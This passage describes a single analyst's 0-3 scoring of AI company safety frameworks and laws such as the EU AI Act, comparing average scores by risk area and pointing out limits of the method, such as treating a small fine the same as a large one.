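The average score was 0.64, and only 2% of the entries earned a 3, almost all of them in two European laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Anthropic's framework averaged 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the AI Act. The gap was wider on security and conflict, where Anthropic's framework averaged 2.3 and the AI Act 0.5. These gaps help explain why legislators copied the companies' documents, which covered the most extreme dangers in more detail than the law did. The frameworks had almost nothing on economic risks such as job losses, where Anthropic's averaged 0.3 and Google DeepMind's zero.

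The 2% figure is less informative than it seems because a voluntary document can hardly earn a 3, so the result depends heavily on how many laws the analyst included. Each of the 21 documents accounts for about 4.8% of the entries, so a single law with penalties for every risk would have more than doubled the total. Many of the low scores are also unsurprising, because a company's framework for catastrophic risk is not meant to address unemployment.

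One analyst did the scoring, but published the excerpts and reasoning so that others could challenge them. The scale measures what a document contains, not whether anyone obeys it. It also treats all penalties alike, so a $1 million fine that a large developer would barely notice gets the same score of 3 as a fine of 3% of its worldwide turnover.
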